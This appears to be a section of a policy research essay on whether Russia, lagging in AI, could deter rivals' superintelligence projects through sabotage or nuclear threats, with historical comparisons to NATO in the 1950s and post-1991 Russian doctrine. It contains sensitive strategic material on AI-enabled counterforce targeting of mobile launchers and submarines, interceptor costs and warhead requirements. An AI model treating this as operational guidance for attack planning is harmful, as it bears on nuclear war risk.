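A state that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project has to know when to act. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest case that this undermines MAIM. Spies can look for chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and would not show up in satellite photographs. A breakthrough may also come faster than an intelligence service can confirm it, and the work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying to monitor a rival is also hard to distinguish from stealing its technology, so it may itself cause a confrontation.

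Arnold's best example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had the world's leading AI companies and had been watching China's progress for years. Russia has fewer experts than the United States who could tell from stolen files whether a new training method was a minor advance or the start of recursive self-improvement. But Western laboratories have been easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, which gives Russia one advantage over the Americans.

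Arnold describes two mistakes a state could make. It might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that the rival is building superintelligence, and attack. Or it might not discover a real superintelligence project until too late. The second mistake would be worse for a laggard than for a close competitor, which might still catch up. A laggard therefore has reason to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack a harmless project.

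Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of the AI race whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They also want states to improve visibility, for example by verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. The first point is correct, though a government that has prepared sabotage plans and announced that it may use them is probably more likely to act on a false alarm. The second is circular, as Abecassis noticed. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Two AI powers might escape this by opening their data centres to each other, but a state that is behind in AI has little to show in return.

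Better information may not prevent an attack. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that a laggard is most likely to strike if the leader's progress is visible or easy to forecast, because the laggard can then see that it is about to lose for good. Sarah Kreps is more hopeful about speed and clarity. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with the research organisation RAND, she argues that faster development could make the strategic situation more stable. Both views might be right about different countries, because clear information would reassure a state that was keeping up, while Russia would learn that it was further behind than it had hoped.

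### Where a laggard could draw the line

Even a state with perfect intelligence about its rivals would have to decide what justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line for MAIM at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is too late because it might leave very little time to respond. He also expects leaders to approach the line in small steps, a tactic known as salami slicing. A model trained to write better software will usually be better at AI research too, so it is hard to say which ordinary improvement crosses the line. Abecassis's prediction of small steps has held up well. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role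 in AI engineering, arguably the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also deny that a red line must be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would get one shot down, but the uncertainty still restrains it. As a last resort, states can use early acts of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

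This is a reasonable defence of ambiguity, but everyone notices the events in its examples, such as a national blackout or a fighter jet in the wrong airspace. The automation of research is harder to notice because it happens gradually inside private companies, where the people doing the work may disagree about how far it has gone. Using sabotage as a warning also requires attacks that are mild but noticeable, and a laggard has fewer of those available.

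*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is even more pessimistic about nuclear threats. It divides the world into superpowers, which can compete in the race, and middle powers, which cannot. Some middle powers have large nuclear arsenals and could try to use them to deter dangerous AI development. But their red lines would be "both hazy and terminal (as opposed to incremental)", so deterrence would be very unreliable. The red lines are hazy because no single event marks when AI becomes an intolerable danger. They are terminal because the state must either tolerate the next small advance or start a nuclear war over it.

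These two weaknesses make each other worse. A government might risk nuclear war over an unmistakable event, or enforce a vague limit with small penalties, but it is hard to believe that any government would risk its own destruction to enforce a vague limit. In the credibility model, the leader gave up its whole programme only if it was nearly certain of a strike. A leader that cannot tell which training run would trigger a strike will rarely be that certain about any particular run.

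The paper bases this judgement on the assumption that AI will automate the main bottlenecks in AI research, after which the best AI also improves fastest and the leader's advantage keeps growing. It considers outcomes much harder to predict if progress stalls before then. The paper expects trailing superpowers to attack when they face defeat, but middle powers to struggle even to make a convincing threat. It is unclear which group Russia belongs to, because it has a superpower's arsenal and a middle power's AI industry. The weak industry seems more important for coercion over AI, because it leaves Russia without the smaller steps between protest and war.

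Other proposals give nuclear weapons a smaller role. The research group Forethought advises middle powers to keep a second-strike capability as leverage for the period when superintelligence arrives, though it says the point is not to use it. It also mentions building American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space, so that a promise to share the benefits would be harder to break. A follow-up to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which Eva B introduced on the forum LessWrong, recommends that middle powers form a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence, even if the superpowers do not cooperate at first. A coalition could apply pressure through trade and supplies as well as weapons, so it would have more of the small penalties that a single nuclear state lacks.

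### Whether attacking first could be rational

Before MAIM appeared, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that Russia or China might rationally attack an American superintelligence project. The paper criticizes Americans who want to race because they assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. It replies that, if so, the Russian and Chinese governments must understand it too, and would see the American project as a threat to their survival.

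Katzke and Futerman expect a limited strike using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps tactical nuclear weapons, because an all-out nuclear attack would bring retaliation in kind. The attacker would hope to destroy enough data centres and chip factories to end the American lead, and to keep the war small because neither side wants a nuclear exchange. The attacker would have to act before the superintelligence existed. As partial evidence, they cite a war game in which the runners-up in an AI race regularly went to war.

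Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals failed to grasp the importance of superintelligence, could not see American progress, or believed they had a good enough chance of winning the race themselves. Russia cannot believe it has such a chance. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a large project could stay secret, because it would use so much energy and employ so many people. This is compatible with Arnold's worry, since a rival may easily see that a project exists but find it very hard to measure its progress. The remaining possibility is that Russia does not regard superintelligence as a mortal danger. Putin's remark in November 2026 that the newest models do not guarantee superiority is some evidence for this.

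Espionage could also reduce the pressure on rivals to attack by letting them keep up. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States faces a dilemma, because it gains little by racing if its secrets leak and may provoke a war if they do not. The dilemma is worse with Russia than with China. Delaney doubts that even China has enough computing power to compete using stolen models, and Russia has far less. A stolen model would help Russia, but probably not enough to remove its fear of being dominated.

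Russia has a stronger motive for sabotage than China under Katzke and Futerman's argument, but it is less likely to succeed. To succeed, an attacker has to eliminate the leader's advantage. China is fairly close behind, so it might do that by disabling enough facilities to set the United States back a year. A country several years behind would have to destroy nearly everything, probably in China as well as in the United States, and an attack on that scale would not be limited.

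Others doubt that any state would go to war over AI. Rendall and colleagues write that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and that it is hard to imagine a government fighting a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. On the last point they cite Burdette and Demelash's RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and Wildeford and Delaney. But they do not rule war out, because the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might do the same if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

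Hendrycks and Khoja think governments are more alert than this. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, even when the stakes are low, and norms can change quickly once officials see what is at stake. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in 2026, which makes such strikes seem less outlandish, although none of the targets were in the United States.

*The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments might restrain advanced AI, raises the possibility that leaders may not be prepared to back an agreement with military force, which would weaken deterrence. But leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. Self-restraint is a useful test of how worried the United States or China is, since either would be giving up a lucrative AI programme. Russia and North Korea have almost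 nothing to give up, so their rivals would find it harder to tell whether they really feared superintelligence or just resented being behind.

The leading country could instead try to reduce its rivals' fear. Foreign governments might expect the United States to use a decisive AI advantage to undermine their countries' very survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". One remedy it considers is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. Delaney sees some value in this but doubts that anything the United States says beforehand could bind it once it was dominant. Because of this commitment problem, a nuclear-armed laggard would want to keep its weapons whatever the documents said.

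### If sabotage only causes delay

Even if a state sees the danger, picks its moment and attacks, Abecassis expects the attack to delay the rival's AI project rather than make it fail. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy. The Stuxnet worm probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and AI chips are spread over many sites with different owners and equipment. Abecassis had not yet seen a tabletop exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

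He fears that a disappointed saboteur would then turn to broader targets. Delay alone is unlikely to deter a government that believes it is competing for world dominance, so the saboteur would have to threaten something worse. That would shift the strategy from denial to punishment, which is harder to threaten credibly. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that the leading state gains little by giving in. If it halts its own programme, it loses about as much as if a rival had sabotaged it, so it may as well continue and hope for the best.

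Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The threat would push developers towards less dangerous methods and make them spend money on protection instead of research. A rival that kept going despite repeated sabotage and refused to talk would also reveal its intentions, so other states could consider stronger measures with more confidence.

These benefits are worth less to a country that is far behind. China could use a six-month delay to catch up, but Russia would still be years behind. To gain anything lasting, Russia would have to keep sabotaging the leaders for as long as they kept building, and risk escalation each time. Although a delay would not by itself bring Russia closer to parity, it might allow time for an international agreement or for someone to steal a good model.

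Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment from an American superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. The numbers are one researcher's judgement, but even the strongest challenger would need all three things to happen. Russia might be as likely as China to expect disempowerment, but the other two probabilities should be lower, since Russia has fewer moderate options for attack and could not offer to slow down in return.

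Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state might attack too early on bad intelligence and start an escalation that nobody can control. They describe the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They think war would be less likely with clear escalation ladders and regular talks than if frightened governments had to improvise. That may be true of the United States and China, which have an interest in each other's restraint. The United States seems less likely to agree with North Korea on which attacks on American companies are acceptable.

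RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that do not depend on such threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI, whoever develops it first.

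The choice between these approaches matters a great deal to states outside the race. MAIM works best if data centres stay exposed, and some of the policies Delaney lists for MAIM's supporters, such as forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity, are meant to leave them open to attack. But the United States cannot make its data centres vulnerable to China alone. A remote site with weak defences is also an easier target for Russia and North Korea, which would have less to lose from an exchange of sabotage. If the leaders follow Frelinger and Mueller and build an industry that can absorb attacks, a laggard will find it much harder to do enough damage without using nuclear weapons.

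## Whether an AI lead could disarm a nuclear state

A rival's AI lead would threaten a nuclear-armed state's survival mainly by taking away its ability to retaliate, so q in the credibility model depends heavily on whether AI could do this. That is partly an engineering question of whether better software and cheaper hardware could find and destroy hundreds of well-hidden weapons at once.

### If deterrence holds, and if it fails

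Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that what happens to nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

If deterrence holds, the winner of the AI race could not safely invade a country able to destroy its cities, even if it had far better missiles, drones and hackers than anyone else. It would gain through proxy conflicts instead. Nuclear powers rarely threaten nuclear war over these, and American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win such wars, so Goldstein and Salib expect the AI leader to start more of them. They don't expect this to make all-out nuclear war much more likely if the leader stays out of nuclear-armed rivals'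 own territory. A United States that had lost the race to China could still deter an invasion, but it probably could not threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea.

By the same reasoning, Russia would keep control of Moscow but lose much of its influence over its neighbours. The distinction between Russia's homeland and its neighbours is not entirely clear, because Russia claims parts of Ukraine as its own territory.

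If AI let one country disable every other nuclear arsenal, deterrence would fail, and that country could demand tribute or annex whatever territory it wanted. Its rivals would probably see this coming and take dangerous steps to keep their ability to retaliate, such as letting more people order a launch or setting weapons to fire automatically. Those steps might not work and might cause an accidental war, so the world would be in grave danger whoever won the AI race.

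Goldstein and Salib are unsure which of these futures is more likely. Nuclear weapons are simple, old and mostly not connected to networks, and no amount of intelligence will make a submarine's engine noise carry better through churning seawater. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake people make about AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to assume it can do anything.

### Finding the weapons

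In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, a translated version of their *Foreign Affairs* article, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) describe three ways to stop a state from retaliating. An attacker could destroy the state's weapons in a single strike, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or build defences that stop whatever it fires. They expect AI to help with all three but doubt that it will be enough.

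Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the most detailed case on the other side. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a disarming attack has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable.

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile from one hiding place to another. Radar satellites can see trucks through cloud, but they pass over a given region only about every 30 minutes, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* A crew can stay under cover until the satellite has gone. Enough satellites would close the gaps, and the United States plans to launch the first of a suitable constellation in 2028. AI would mainly help read the images. Winter-Levy told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects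 more data than its analysts can process. Software trained on pictures of launchers, which China parades through Beijing, could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to search and bombard.

The defender has cheap countermeasures. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, fabric over the mesh blocks cameras, and decoy trucks add false targets. Pimpale thinks a state could put these in place within months. If the attacker then used satellite-mounted lasers to detect exhaust leaking through the mesh, the defender would need sealed tunnels or electric launchers, which cost much more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that better sensors would not be enough, because an attacker that knows where every launcher is must still send that information to its weapons and wait for them to arrive, and by then the launchers will have moved.

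Submarines are harder to find, and missing one could be disastrous, since a single boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. The United States tracked Soviet submarines well from the 1960s to the 1980s by listening with seabed microphones and following them with its own submarines. Pimpale doubts it can still do this. He suggests combining radar satellites that detect a submarine's faint wake, lasers that reach about 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones that follow each boat. If AI speeds up design and production enough, he thinks this could make submarines visible within two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take five to seven.

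Horowitz replies that underwater drones are short of power and struggle to communicate, and that deploying enough sensors would require advances in batteries and miniaturization as well as AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy adds that a defender can play recorded submarine noise through loudspeakers to create false targets. Winter-Levy also cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about technology in general, but thinks AI could put one side many years ahead of the other.

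AI can also help the side hiding its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Edward Geist's argument that AI may make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". If so, an attacker with excellent sensors might still not know which of its targets were real.

### Stopping the order and the missiles

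A state cannot hide missiles in silos, but it can fire them before the attacker's warheads land, which is called launch on warning. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast could reach inland targets in about ten. In a 2006 study that Pimpale draws on, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to decide whether to launch. Pimpale roughly estimates that killing those leaders might delay a launch by another ten minutes. He considers this the part of the attack that depends least on AI, although AI could make hacking much more useful for confusing early-warning systems.

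Winter-Levy and Lalwani think command networks are too well protected to eliminate. Some bunkers lie at least 700 metres down in solid rock, and a hacker would need constant access to the enemy's systems, which the enemy might notice. The attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real network without seeming to start a war. Even if the attack eliminated the network, the enemy might still retaliate. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Perimeter system was also designed to allow retaliation after such an attack.

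Some weapons would almost certainly survive, so Pimpale's scheme relies on missile defence. The United States has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting. Pimpale imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. In his illustration of the present economics, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, which favours the attacker. The defender would gain the cost advantage if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the laggard's missiles still cost $1 million.

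But that is a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold one. In his example, a tenfold fall would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, and decoys would still be cheaper than either. Even tenfold seems optimistic given the company accounts he cites. At the launch firms Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research, development and overheads make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The remaining savings would have to come from production, where people would still have to weld, assemble and launch the rockets. Pimpale finds some waste there. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

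He also expects better guidance to make an attack easier to contemplate. A warhead that lands within 10 to 15 metres of a silo needs a yield of only 0.3 kilotons to destroy it, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. A more accurate attack would also need fewer warheads. Lieber and Press estimated that destroying the 799 targets they counted in Russia would take 2,890 warheads. Using that many would leave about 800 in today's American stockpile to deter China.

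### How soon it could happen

Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could, in two to five years, develop the ability to disarm a nuclear state. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt this, and treats Russia only as a potential target. His scenario is set in the mid-2030s. The attack would work best as a surprise in peacetime, when most of the enemy's weapons are in known places.

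The AI in this scenario is arriving earlier than Pimpale predicted. He expected that by the early 2030s models would complete software tasks lasting several days, but by late 2026 the leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His estimate of two to five years is still a judgement about many classified systems, all of which have to work.

The main disagreement is over whether the attacker can move faster than the defender. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) agrees with Pimpale that AI is making mobile targets trackable, but observes that technological advantages do not last long because rivals copy or counter them. Pimpale thinks a country with better AI would also overcome those countermeasures faster. This is plausible for software and for submarines, which take years to replace, but much less so for mobile launchers, because a defender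 can hang mesh over a road faster than an attacker can fill an orbit with satellites. The defender would also see the attacker deploying 100,000 interceptors. Pimpale suggests disguising some of the hardware, for example as data centres in space, but a secret programme on that scale would have to stay hidden through years of espionage.

Winter-Levy worries more about hidden advances. If an intelligence agency gets much better at reading data it already collects, its rival may not know that its launchers have become easier to find. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations low priority and concentrating on uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. But intelligence analysis could itself expose mobile launchers.

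A president would also have to trust the system. Nobody can test a disarming attack in advance, and the attacker could lose many of its cities if something went wrong. Even when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. But some strategists see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and Winter-Levy notes that this view has long shaped American policy. An AI lead that let the United States destroy 90% of a rival's arsenal might therefore make American threats more believable without making anyone willing to attack.

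In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a one-step lead would give a decisive advantage. The leader might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could prevent that through theft or sabotage. This should reassure China more than Russia. Russia is already far behind, so its safety depends more on how hard it is to develop the means to disarm it.

### Russia and North Korea

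The size of an arsenal matters a great deal when an attacker has to destroy all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state has 300 launchers and another has 20, and that the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each launcher.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 300 | Chance that none of 300 survives | Average survivors out of 20 | Chance that none of 20 survives |
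| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 30 | Almost zero | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 15 | Almost zero | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 0.2 | 82% |

An attacker that was 95% effective would usually leave the smaller state with one or two missiles, which today's 44 American interceptors might stop. The larger state would have about 15 left. In practice, failures would not be independent, because a single breakthrough could expose every launcher, or they could all survive if the attacker relied on a faulty assumption. Even so, a larger arsenal is harder to disarm.

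Russia resembles the larger state. It has thousands of warheads, a vast territory, and submarines that patrol close to its own coast, where its navy can protect them. Its main weakness is that, according to Pimpale, it keeps its mobile launchers in garrisons except in a crisis, so an attacker who struck by surprise would not have to search for them.

North Korea is much more exposed. It has to hide a much smaller arsenal in less than a hundredth of Russia's land area. Like Russia, it puts long-range missiles on trucks, but it has yet to show that it can keep nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea for months. It is also more vulnerable to missile defence. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles but certainly not Russia's. An AI lead could thus threaten North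 Korea's ability to hit American cities long before it threatened Russia's, and North Korea would be less able than Russia to respond.

### Protecting the arsenal instead

A state worried about being disarmed can make its weapons harder to destroy instead of attacking anyone's data centres, and it doesn't need frontier AI to do so. Winter-Levy and Lalwani list several ways: building more warheads, putting more of them on mobile launchers, driving the launchers faster, letting their crews decide when to fire, and cutting the number of steps before a launch. Russia could also send more launchers and submarines on patrol in peacetime, which would spoil the surprise attack that Pimpale considers easiest.

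Pimpale objects that a laggard could lose a long building contest, because each new silo might cost it more than the leader would spend to defeat that silo. This objection depends on the steep fall in costs he predicts, and it applies less to netting, decoys and extra patrols than to silos. North Korea has little money or space, so it would reach the limits of such measures sooner than Russia.

Other measures protect the arsenal but make war more likely. Launchers that move faster crash more often, and crews with the authority to fire may do so by mistake. Horowitz argues that the less confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the more likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. It might automate early warning with software trained on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. It might also put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, which could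 stay at sea for years but would have nobody on board to question an order. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls for nuclear powers to keep effective human control and move away from prompt retaliation, but a state that expects to lose its weapons within minutes will find the latter very hard to accept.

Goldstein and Salib describe more extreme options. A state could set its arsenal to launch unless someone regularly sent a coded message to stop it. It could also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by exploding a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which no missile defence could prevent. Pimpale considers a similar threat using bombs designed to produce extra fallout. Most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so the state would mainly poison its own people, and the leading state could prepare by protecting its food supply. This threat is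 even harder to believe than an ordinary nuclear one.

A treaty limiting satellites and interceptors would be safer, but the leader would have little reason to sign unless it gained something too. Pimpale expects the leader to demand concessions that reflect its future strength, such as access to natural resources, which Russia has in abundance. He suggests that the leader make its promises more credible by putting missile designs or AI models in escrow, to be released to the laggard if the leader cheats.

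Protecting its deterrent keeps a state alive but does not slow its rival's AI. The leader can go on training models, growing richer and winning influence abroad while its rival's launchers sit under their nets. Protection also weakens any threat to go to war over AI. If the leader sees that Russia can afford to protect its deterrent, it has less reason to believe that Russia would risk destruction to stop a training run.

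That could change if the protective measures began to fail, but by then data centres might be the wrong target. Pimpale points out that attacking AI infrastructure is useful only early on, before AI has helped to build the weapons. But at that stage the laggard would have little evidence that it was in danger. Later it would have more reason to threaten the satellites and interceptors. It could count these, so they would at least make a clearer red line than an AI model.

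## Nuclear weapons in place of missing divisions: NATO in the 1950s, Russia after 1991

A state behind in AI that used nuclear threats to make up for its weakness would be following earlier examples. In the 1950s NATO had too few soldiers to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, so it planned to use nuclear weapons instead. After 1991 Russia had the weaker army and adopted much the same plan.

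### The divisions NATO did not raise

NATO had about 12 divisions in December 1949, according to its first Secretary General, Ismay, in *NATO the first five years 1949-1954*. (A division could have from 10,000 to 25,000 men.) The Korean War frightened the allies into rearming, and by December 1951 they had about 35. At Lisbon in February 1952 they agreed to have 42 divisions ready to fight by the end of 1954, and another 48 that they could mobilize within thirty days.

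NATO members soon fell behind the plan. Duffield's *Lisbon Agreement on NATO Force Levels* recounts that they met the first year's target of 25 ready divisions but raised only 20 of the nearly 29 reserve divisions planned. The main reason was that the plan's economic assumptions were too optimistic. Ismay mentions that two member states held no reserve training in 1953 because they could not afford it. The fear of war had also faded. Watson's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1953-1954* (1998) reports that General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, partly blamed a dangerous hope that nuclear weapons alone could win a war.

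In April 1953 the allies cut their goal for the end of that year from about 72 divisions to 57. These figures leave out Greece and Turkey, which joined NATO in 1952. With them included, Ismay could soon count some 100 divisions, but well over a third were Greek or Turkish, and Watson notes that those countries needed them at home. Time's *NATO Atomic Strategy* observed that NATO seemed to be meeting its objectives because it kept trimming them. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded the allied forces in Europe, reported in May 1953 that those forces would be "critically weak" against a full-scale Soviet attack.

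### Eisenhower's New Look

President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 wanting to balance the budget. The federal deficit that fiscal year was $9.4 billion, and tax cuts already in law would soon cost the government another $8 billion a year. That October, Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2, a secret policy paper in which the National Security Council (1953) sought to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy. The Council wanted enough strength to deter the Soviet Union "at the lowest feasible cost", with the emphasis on massive retaliation. In a war, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Smith (1953) informed Eisenhower in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* that the State and Defense Departments had soon disagreed about what that meant.

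Watson's account shows that the strategy closely followed the budget. Early in October 1953 the Joint Chiefs asked for slightly larger forces, which would have brought military spending to $43 billion against a target of $40 billion. Their new chairman, Admiral Arthur Radford, told the Council that they could not in good conscience recommend fewer men, but suggested that they might find savings if they could assume that American forces would use nuclear weapons immediately in any war. Three days later the Secretary of Defense told the Chiefs to assume that American forces would use nuclear weapons whenever it was to their military advantage, and to plan for fewer men. By December the Chiefs had agreed to cut almost 600,000 men, although the Soviet army had not shrunk.

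| | Spending, fiscal 1953 | Spending, fiscal 1956 | Personnel, December 1952 | Personnel, June 1956 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Army | $16.6 billion | $8.7 billion | 1.53 million | 1.03 million |
| Navy and Marine Corps | $11.6 billion | $9.7 billion | 1.04 million | 0.87 million |
| Air Force | $15.2 billion | $16.7 billion | 0.98 million | 0.91 million |
| Total, including joint programmes | $43.9 billion | $35.8 billion | 3.56 million | 2.81 million |

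Some of this would have happened anyway, because the Korean War ended in July 1953. But peace does not explain why the Air Force grew from 98 wings to 131 while the Army lost a third of its soldiers. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, described the result as "more basic security at less cost" in a speech reproduced in the U.S. Army's *The Army and the New Look*. The Council had already warned in NSC 162/2 that the threat would deter local attacks less well as the Soviet arsenal grew, and Ridgway raised a similar objection when he retired in 1955.

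### NATO follows

In December 1954 the allies adopted the same approach for Europe. In the planning paper MC 48, NATO (1954) expected Soviet forces to outnumber its own by at least two to one on the ground. Its Military Committee concluded that the alliance could not defend Europe with the resources it had unless it used nuclear weapons at once, even if the Soviet Union had not used them, and that a delay of hours could be fatal. According to a record held by the National Security Archive, Eisenhower also had no doubt that quick use of atomic weapons would be essential, given the forces NATO could expect to have.

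The Committee also explained how the weapons would help on the battlefield. An army has to concentrate to break through a strong defensive line, which makes the army a good nuclear target. If it spreads out to protect itself, it attacks less effectively. NATO was therefore threatening denial as well as punishment, since the weapons might stop the invasion.

They could not do so without soldiers. The Committee thought that even with nuclear weapons, NATO would need West German troops to hold a line along the Rhine, and the allies arranged for West Germany to raise twelve divisions. The United States had increased its force in Europe from one division to five during the Korean War and kept most of it there. The allies also saved less than they might have hoped. Watson reports that early studies by the Supreme Commander's staff suggested that nuclear war would require more forces, mainly aircraft,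 and that Eisenhower's advisers saw little hope of lower costs for NATO.

When the allies approved MC 48, they also avoided promising to carry out its plans, recording that governments would still make that decision. Watson doubts that governments would have remained free to decide in a crisis, since a commander whose only workable plan was nuclear would have pressed hard for permission to use it. The Soviet Union had reason to fear this too, which probably made the threat more believable.

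It is hard to tell whether the threat worked. The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, but the National Security Council had judged in 1953 that the Soviets were unlikely to start a general war in the next two years. American nuclear weapons were one of several reasons the council gave.

### Russia becomes the weaker side

In 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It gave up little by doing so, because its conventional forces in Europe were larger than NATO's. Russia dropped the promise in its first full military doctrine, in November 1993. By then the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, had dissolved, and Moscow could not afford the army it had inherited. That army shrank from about 2.8 million people in 1992 to about 1.2 million by the end of the decade. Between 1994 and 1996 it failed to defeat separatists in Chechnya, a small region of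 Russia.

The Kosovo war made Russian leaders feel this weakness more sharply. NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslavia, which had friendly relations with Russia, for 78 days in 1999 without authorization from the United Nations Security Council. Russia could do little except protest. NATO's precision weapons were especially worrying because they could cripple a country without an invasion, and Russian officers could imagine NATO intervening over Chechnya in the same way. That June, Russian forces held an exercise called Zapad-99, in which they practised defending Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, against a NATO attack. When the conventional defence failed in the exercise, bombers simulated a limited nuclear strike.

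The military doctrine that Vladimir Putin approved in April 2000 allowed Russia to answer a large-scale conventional attack with nuclear weapons "in situations critical to the national security" of the country. Tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges than the missiles aimed at American cities, suited this policy. In 1991 and 1992 Moscow had promised to cut them deeply, but it kept far more than the United States did. In 2018 the Pentagon put the number at up to 2,000. That figure includes depth charges and warheads for air defence, so it overstates how many Russia could use against an advancing army.

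Russia relied less on nuclear threats once it had money for better conventional weapons. After its war with Georgia in 2008 exposed how badly equipped its army was, it began a major reform and bought long-range precision missiles. The doctrine of 2010 permitted a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state". The doctrine of 2014 kept this condition and added the idea of non-nuclear deterrence. In October 2015 Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired conventional cruise missiles at targets in Syria, about 1,500 kilometres away. (Russia issued further nuclear policy documents in 2020 and 2024.)

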